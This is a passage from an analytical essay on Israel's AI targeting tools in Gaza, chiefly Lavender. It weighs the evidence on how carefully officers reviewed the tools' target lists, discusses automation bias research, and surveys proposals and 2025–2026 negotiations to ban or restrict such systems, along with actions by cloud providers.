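Cox also said that Elliott had misread targeting doctrine. In US practice, "collateral damage estimation" is a formal method used mainly to determine which commander has the authority to approve a strike. The full version is required only for targets that planners select in advance. A shorter version exists for fleeting targets, and troops defending themselves need neither, though the law of war still applies to them. A missing estimate therefore does not prove that anyone ignored civilians. Elliott replied that most of the early targets should have received the full version, because Israel had no troops inside Gaza to protect and it was hard to believe that all the sites were active rocket launchers. That seems right for buildings but is less clear for a militant who comes home for one night, since he is a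 fleeting target even though his house is not.

Elliott and Cox also disagreed about Fire Factory, another Israeli AI tool, which reportedly combines developing a target with choosing the weapon. Elliott wanted intelligence staff kept separate from the operations staff who plan the strike. Cox replied that the two groups work side by side for good reason and that separating them would endanger more civilians. Elliott then cited an Australian inquiry into special forces in Afghanistan, in which a witness said that operations staff had made it harder for analysts to do their job.

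Cox's argument about legal review is stronger. He pointed out that having a lawyer review every strike is good practice where feasible but not a legal duty, and that commanders can apply the law themselves. Elliott did not really contest this, but replied that Israel itself cites legal review when it defends its air strikes, so the quality of that review is a fair subject. The duty of precautions falls on whoever plans or decides an attack, lawyer or not, so a strike may be lawful without a lawyer's review, though probably not if nobody properly verified it.

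### What the pace of bombing can show

Elliott's other evidence is the pace of strikes in the first days. The air force announced that it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. +972 cites a military count of 2,687 targets in the first five days, or about 22 an hour. These must be counts of different things, since a running total could not have fallen between the hundredth hour and the end of the fifth day. Perhaps one is a count of separate points of impact and the other of whole sites.

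Either rate gives an average review time only if one also knows how many people were reviewing. If $n$ reviewers are on duty around the clock and $r$ targets arrive each hour, the average time available for each target is

$$t = \frac{n}{r}$$

Elliott guesses that about ten military lawyers were on duty at any one time. At 36 targets an hour, each target could have had about 17 minutes of one lawyer's time, and at 22 an hour, about 27 minutes. Elliott finds it implausible that so few lawyers could review targets diligently at this speed. Seventeen minutes is certainly not long to consider the destruction of an apartment block, though it is about 50 times longer than 20 seconds.

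For intelligence analysts, the numbers are even less conclusive, because the pace is compatible with both careful review and almost none. To give every target eight hours of an analyst's time, the military would have needed 288 analysts on duty at once at the higher rate, or about 180 at the lower one. Unit 8200 has thousands of people. But a single officer who spent 20 seconds on each target could approve 180 an hour, five times the higher rate.

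The figures from the first five days of the war have two further problems as evidence. As Elliott acknowledges, some of the targets were probably sites the military had examined before the war, although it would still have needed a fresh estimate of the civilians present. Abraham's sources also said that officers began adopting Lavender's lists wholesale about two weeks into the war, so these figures cannot test that claim. They do show that the military was in a great hurry, which makes the officers' account more believable but does not confirm it.

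### Whether the use of the tools was lawful

Human Rights Watch examined Lavender, the Gospel, Where's Daddy? and a fourth tool, which tracks mobile phones to estimate how many people have left each part of Gaza. Officers told journalists they used the resulting map to decide what actions and weapons were permissible in an area. But a position estimated from phone masts is imprecise, and Israel had cut off the electricity people needed to charge their phones. A block full of people with dead phones could look empty. Even an analyst who carefully verified the target's identity would not correct that error.

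Human Rights Watch also considers Lavender's apparent method inadequate for identifying lawful targets, because the grounds for suspicion come from an algorithm and not from the law of war. It concludes that if officers act on the tools' output without enough scrutiny or other information, and civilians are harmed as a result, Israel violates the laws of war and may be committing war crimes. It could not document when and where the military used the tools, so it did not establish that this had happened in any particular strike.

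Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist, and Taylor Kate Woodcock, a researcher in international law, go further in *Automating civilian harm* (June 2026), where they argue that using Lavender leads to systematic violations of the law of war. In an interview with the German news site netzpolitik.org, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), they say that Lavender's score reflects the probability of "membership in or closeness to militant groups", and that everyone above the threshold becomes a target. If the system works this way, it is clearly a legal problem, because closeness to an armed group does not make anyone a lawful target. Whoever sets the threshold also accepts in advance that some civilians will score above it.

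Their argument assumes that a high score leads more or less automatically to targeting, which the military denies. If an analyst really investigates each person, a high score is only a reason to look more closely, and using even quite an inaccurate score need not break the law. Woodcock also says that the Israeli military describes Lavender as an advanced system for tracking down and targeting militants, but the military has insisted since April 2024 that it is a database. Rehak (2026), in *AI as moral red herring in warfare*, even calls civilian harm the "actual goal" of such systems, but the way the software calculates a score cannot establish intent.

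The Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan defend the process, arguing, in Elliott's summary, that the tools perform only "a very preliminary" part of targeting. Legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers then examine the recommendations in a "target room", and Mimran says that they sometimes reject them. Defence sources similarly told Ynetnews that hundreds of potential targets had failed at the approval stages, citing proportionality and the possible presence of hostages. They did not mention rejecting anyone because he turned out to be a civilian. The rejections are evidence that the later checks were real, but it is impossible to say how strict they were without the total number of proposals.

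Some also argue more generally that AI can protect civilians. CNA, an American research organisation, analysed more than 2,000 incidents of civilian harm, identified 12 ways such harm occurs, and concluded that AI could help with all of them, at least partly. Matías Rott, a cyber intelligence expert quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary*, gives the example of software that shows planners that attacking a building from one side would endanger the house next door, while attacking from the other side would not. These are good reasons to use AI for planning strikes and estimating harm. They apply less well to Lavender, which the officers said they used to find more people to attack. An army can use the time that software saves to check each target or to attack more of them.

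In the opinion article *On the AI-Driven Targeting System in Gaza*, Neustein (2026) defends Lavender more bluntly, arguing that Israel was fighting under severe time pressure and that human analysts could not have produced tens of thousands of targets in a few weeks. Without Lavender, he argues, Israel would have had to flatten whole areas. This is hard to reconcile with the military's own account, because if analysts still investigated every person independently, Lavender might have shortened their searches, but most of the bottleneck would have remained.

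### Whether people catch the software's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Recent experiments suggest that it is a real danger in decisions of this kind, but not inevitable.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues asked people to play the operator of an armed drone. Participants briefly saw a series of pictures marked as enemies or allies, then had to recall how one of them had been marked. A robot then gave its opinion, which was chosen at random, and participants could change their answer. They often changed it when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from about 70 to about 50 per cent.

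Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), ran an identification experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. This partly supports the military's emphasis on trained analysts, provided their training covers the software's weaknesses.

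None of these participants were intelligence officers making real decisions, and Holbrook's had only a fleeting memory to compare with the robot's advice. But an officer with 20 seconds and no raw intelligence is not in a much better position. It may even be rational for him to agree. If the software is right nine times out of ten, an officer who accepts everything will be right just as often, and probably more often than if he guessed, but he will catch none of its mistakes. Human control is meaningful only if the officer has information that the software did not have, or at least the time to question how it used the information it had.

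### The records that would settle the dispute

Noah Sylvia, the RUSI analyst, concluded in a later article that outsiders cannot determine the capabilities of the military's systems precisely because the military had not given them access (Sylvia, 2025). But much of the disagreement is about ordinary facts that the military's files should contain.

Lavender's technical documentation would show whether it produces a rating, and a dated list of thresholds would show whether officers lowered them when targets ran short. The version of the intelligence procedure in force in October 2023 also matters, because the military says it updates the procedure as needed. Any order from later that month allowing officers to adopt Lavender's lists, and the results of the sample that reportedly justified the order, would test the officers' most important claim.

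The most useful evidence would be the logs of the approval process, if the military kept them. Investigators could use them to check how long each file was open, which sources the analyst consulted and how often analysts rejected a name. If Lavender marked about one in ten people by mistake, analysts who were really checking should have rejected about a tenth of the names. A rejection rate close to zero would mean that they were simply approving the list, however long they took. To examine the casualty limits, investigators would need the file on each strike, with the expected civilian deaths, the commander's reasons and the assessment made afterwards.

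Human Rights Watch sent the military detailed questions on 13 May 2024 and had received no answer when it published its findings that September. Some of these records would expose intelligence sources, so the military has a legitimate reason not to publish them in full. It could still give them to an independent investigator in confidence. Publishing the monthly rejection rate and the median review time would also reveal very little about its sources.

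## Whether to ban, restrict or permit AI that proposes targets

No treaty specifically regulates AI that proposes targets, and governments disagree about whether one should. Access Now would ban such AI. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, accepts that armies may use decision-support systems but wants limits on how they use them. The Israeli military says it already uses its tools lawfully, and Israel has voted against a UN resolution that only set up talks on military AI.

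### The case for each position

Access Now wants to ban target generation, predictive policing and biometric mass surveillance, and to "abolish the surveillance infrastructure" and the biometric databases behind them. Abolition is its most radical demand, but it follows from the rest of the argument, because software like Lavender is useless without data on most of the population, and an army that already has the data can add the software quickly once a war begins.

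The best argument for a ban is that it would not depend on reviewers being patient. Rules about careful use have to work even when officers are angry, tired and short of targets. By the officers' account, the checks on junior suspects shrank under those conditions to confirming that the target was a man.

The main difficulty with a ban, apart from the problem of definition, is that nobody knows what an army would do instead. It might go back to carefully building the case for each of a few dozen targets, which would probably save many lives. Or it might bomb whole districts without naming targets. Access Now does not discuss the second possibility.

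The ICRC's call for a new treaty concerns autonomous weapons. On decision support, it has argued that software may inform commanders' legal judgements but must not replace them. The outcome text of the 2026 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, REAIM (2026), describes possible limits in some detail. It recommends testing each system for a defined use, training its operators in its weaknesses, reviewing its legality and keeping audit trails. This approach is attractive because it aims to prevent unchecked strikes while leaving armies free to use software that, for example, warns them about a nearby hospital.

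The Israeli military says its procedures already require an independent examination of every target. A treaty that demanded "human verification" would repeat an order that, if the officers are right, people were already ignoring. Limits of this kind need to include something an inspector can measure.

Airport security offers one possible model. Screening machines insert fake images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags, and supervisors record how many of them the staff notice. An army could similarly add invented civilian profiles to the lists its analysts review, and remove them before anyone plans a strike. If a share $e$ of the real names are errors, and analysts catch a share $d$ of those errors without rejecting any real militants, the error rate after review is

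$$e' = \frac{e(1-d)}{1-ed}$$

If analysts catch half the errors, the reported error rate of 10 per cent falls to 5.3 per cent, and if they catch nine in ten, it falls to 1.1 per cent. If they catch none, it stays at 10 per cent, even if they formally approve every target. A binding rule could set a minimum for $d$. The test would not catch every kind of mistake, such as those caused by a phone changing hands.

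Those who think existing law is enough can point out that using a computer did not make anything B. described lawful. The rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to an attack whether the target came from Lavender, an informant or a guess. If officers broke those rules, it is unclear why they would obey new ones. Supporters of this view also argue that better data can spare civilians, and the REAIM text likewise states that military AI can "improve the protection of civilians".

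This is a good argument against new rules that merely restate old ones, but existing law governs the strike without clearly requiring anyone to test the software first. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review the legality of new weapons, means and methods of warfare. Israel has not joined the protocol, and lawyers disagree about whether the article covers software that only informs a decision. A testing requirement would therefore add to the general duty to verify targets.

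### What a ban would have to define

If governments banned "AI target generation", the Israeli military could argue that the ban does not cover Lavender because it is only a database. A ban would therefore need a definition that does not depend on what the military calls its software.

| What the ban forbids | Would it cover Lavender? | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Software that selects targets | Not on the military's account, because a person makes the selection | An army can escape it by adding a formal approval |
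| Software that rates people by likely membership of an armed group | Yes, if the officers are right about the ratings | An ordinary database can produce a crude rating |
| Any software that combines intelligence about individuals for targeting | Yes, even if it is only a database | It would take away records that could show a suspect is a civilian |

The middle definition fits Access Now's complaint best, but it is easy to evade. Suppose a database records whether each person has five suspicious features, such as a recent change of phone. Let $x_i$ be 1 if the person has feature $i$ and 0 otherwise. Then

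$$s = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5$$

is already a rating from 0 to 5. An analyst who asks the database for everyone with at least four of the features has produced a list of suspects without any machine learning. It would probably be a worse list than Lavender's. A ban limited to AI could thus push an army towards cruder software, while a ban on all such queries would reach most modern intelligence work.

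A definition based on use might work better. States could forbid attacks on anyone identified mainly by a statistical score, whatever software produced it. But the Israeli military says it already has a similar rule, so this narrow ban comes close to the position of those who want limits. In practice, it may differ fairly little from strict limits.

Verification is harder still. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention can visit factories and measure stocks, but an army can copy, rename or delete software in minutes. The damage from a bomb also doesn't show whether the army used Lavender to choose the target. Inspectors would need access to classified intelligence systems during a war, and it is hard to imagine any major military agreeing to that.

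A ban can still be worth having without inspections. In 1995 states banned laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness and created no inspectorate to enforce the ban. But armies had little need for blinding lasers, whereas they want software that searches intelligence. A ban on target generation would have to rely heavily on whistleblowers, who first revealed Lavender to the public.

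### Why the present rules miss these tools

The main UN talks concern lethal autonomous weapons, which The Jerusalem Post's *UN 'killer robots' talks end without binding agreement, militaries resist* describes as needing no "separate human authorization for each attack". Even on B.'s account, a person authorised each of the attacks involving Lavender. The definition sets no minimum for how much that person must know or how long they must think, so a 20-second approval is enough to exclude Lavender.

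States could close the gap by treating a purely formal approval as no approval, so that the software, the officer and the aircraft together count as an autonomous weapon. This would address the problem of officers approving targets without real review, but it would make the classification depend on the officer's behaviour. The same system could change from a permitted decision aid to a forbidden weapon when officers became too busy to review its targets properly. Regulating decision support separately would be simpler.

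The European Union's AI Act does not fill the gap, because Article 2(3) exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act does partly meet Access Now's peacetime demands. Since February 2025 it has banned using AI to predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, that a person will commit a crime, and it restricts live facial recognition by police in public places. The odd result is that a European police force may not use a profile alone to predict that someone will steal a car, but the Act places no limit on an army that uses one to decide whom to bomb. The drafters explained the military exemption by saying that international law is the better framework for lethal force.

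Israel signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. Article 3(4) excludes "matters relating to national defence", so the convention does not cover Lavender. A separate clause lets governments exempt activities that protect national security, though these must still comply with international law. That clause could matter for the surveillance that supplies Lavender's data, because some of it takes place outside armed conflict.

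### The negotiations of 2026

The review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons, met in Geneva in November 2026. In September, the treaty's 128 parties had agreed on a text defining such weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Brazil and six other countries then proposed starting negotiations on rules for them. Midway through the conference, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

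They did not get one, because the convention works by consensus and any party can block a decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, writes that at about two in the morning on the final night, the draft still provided for states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions were gone. Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the Associated Press account in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also says that states will "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* lists Israel with Russia and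 the United States among the opponents.

The failure probably matters less for Lavender than it seems, since a successful treaty might well have left out such tools. Campaigners want them included. In a statement quoted by Løvold, Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots spoke of autonomous weapons technology "including AI in the targeting cycle". The new mandate is vague enough for states to raise the subject, but any one state can also keep it out.

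Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution on military AI in general by 166 votes to 5 in November 2025. Israel, the United States, Russia, North Korea and Burundi voted against. The American delegation said the text risked leading to a "global governance regime" with central control of the technology, although the resolution's main practical step was a three-day meeting.

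That meeting took place in Geneva in June 2026, without the United States. It did deal directly with software that proposes targets. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that participants discussed measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to voluntary pledges, but reached no consensus. Russia opposed anything binding. By then the issue was no longer mainly about Gaza, because American forces had used a system called Maven to help identify targets in Iran earlier that year.

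*UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that the First Committee adopted a further resolution on 30 October 2026 with the support of 171 states. The resolution provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use. General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states, and holding a dialogue falls well short of adopting a rule. The Assembly has been more direct about nuclear weapons. The United Nations record shows that in 2025 it demanded human control over nuclear command systems by 118 votes to 9, with Israel again opposed.

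The REAIM summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026 produced the text that deals most directly with tools like Lavender. States agreed in it that decision-support systems "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". The Israeli military already describes its tools this way, so it could accept that sentence without changing anything. The text's paragraph on audit trails would be more useful, because these records could show whether analysts really examined each name.

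But the text is voluntary, and it has fewer endorsements than the previous summit's, which had more than 60. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed at the summit, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The list in the Spanish foreign ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since grown to 45, without Israel, the United States or China. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute, notes that the new text omits three of the five core recommendations from the process's own expert commission, and that there may not be another summit.

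### What technology companies can control

Armies increasingly rent computing from private companies, which can refuse service without waiting for a treaty. Access Now accuses Google, Amazon and Meta of risking complicity in atrocity crimes, though the evidence differs a good deal from company to company.

Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli government under Project Nimbus, a contract of about $1.2 billion signed in 2021. Time magazine reported in April 2024 that Israel's defence ministry had its own entry point into Google's cloud. That August, Abraham reported that military intelligence was storing surveillance data with Amazon. Google has replied that Nimbus serves government ministries and is "not directed at" sensitive military work "relevant to weapons or intelligence services". Amazon has said, more generally, that it wants to make its technology available to all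 its customers. The reporting makes it hard to call Nimbus purely civilian, but there is no public evidence that Lavender runs on either company's cloud.

The charge against Meta is much weaker. Access Now writes only that "it has been suggested" that Lavender uses WhatsApp metadata (records of who contacts whom). The suggestion seems to go back to the WhatsApp example in the book by Unit 8200's commander. WhatsApp replied that it had no information that the reports were accurate, that it has no backdoors, and that it does not give data in bulk to any government. The suggestion and WhatsApp's reply could both be true. An intelligence service can read group memberships from a hacked or captured phone, and The Intercept reported in May 2024 that WhatsApp's own security staff had warned that governments could infer contacts by watching internet traffic. If the data reached Lavender in either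 of these ways, Meta would be at fault for failing to protect its users, not for deciding to help the army.

Microsoft is the only company known to have cut off services to part of the Israeli military. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and intelligence sources said officers had used the calls to help choose bombing targets. In May, Microsoft had said it had found no evidence of its technology being used to harm people in Gaza. After the new report it opened a second review, and on 25 September it disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of the defence ministry. Its president, Brad Smith, said the company had not looked at the customer's data. The review relied on Microsoft's own business records, which supported parts of the report.

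This shows that a supplier can sometimes detect misuse without reading secret files, whereas inspectors enforcing a ban would struggle to do so. But Microsoft acted under terms of service that forbid mass surveillance of civilians, not under any rule about targeting, and it kept its other Israeli contracts. The Guardian also reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of Microsoft's European data centre within days of the August article. A military with other suppliers or its own servers might keep the capability, although switching would take time and money.

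Google and Amazon may have less freedom to do the same. In October 2025 the three outlets reported that the Nimbus contract forbids both companies from suspending Israel's access, even if it breaks their terms of service. The companies denied evading any legal obligations. In February of that year, Google had already dropped its voluntary pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

Access Now's later work has focused on these companies. In October 2024 it published *Big Tech and the risk of genocide in Gaza*, about what they were doing to avoid contributing to abuses. In autumn 2025 it joined Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and others in a letter urging Microsoft to go further than the September suspension. Pressing companies is more practical than waiting for a ban, though it works best against those that care about their reputation and have kept the contractual right to stop service.

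### Whether the reporting changed any rules

Microsoft's decision is the clearest policy change traceable to reporting on Gaza, but it came from the 2025 investigation into stored phone calls, not from the articles on Lavender and the Gospel.

The reporting is more loosely linked to diplomacy. Two days after the Lavender article appeared, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he was "deeply troubled" by reports that Israel was using AI to identify targets. The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI later that year. But South Korea and the Netherlands, which led the resolution, had organised the earlier REAIM summits, which began in February 2023, eight months before the war. The reporting gave diplomats a vivid example and probably made decision support harder to ignore, but it has not led to a binding rule on AI that proposes targets.
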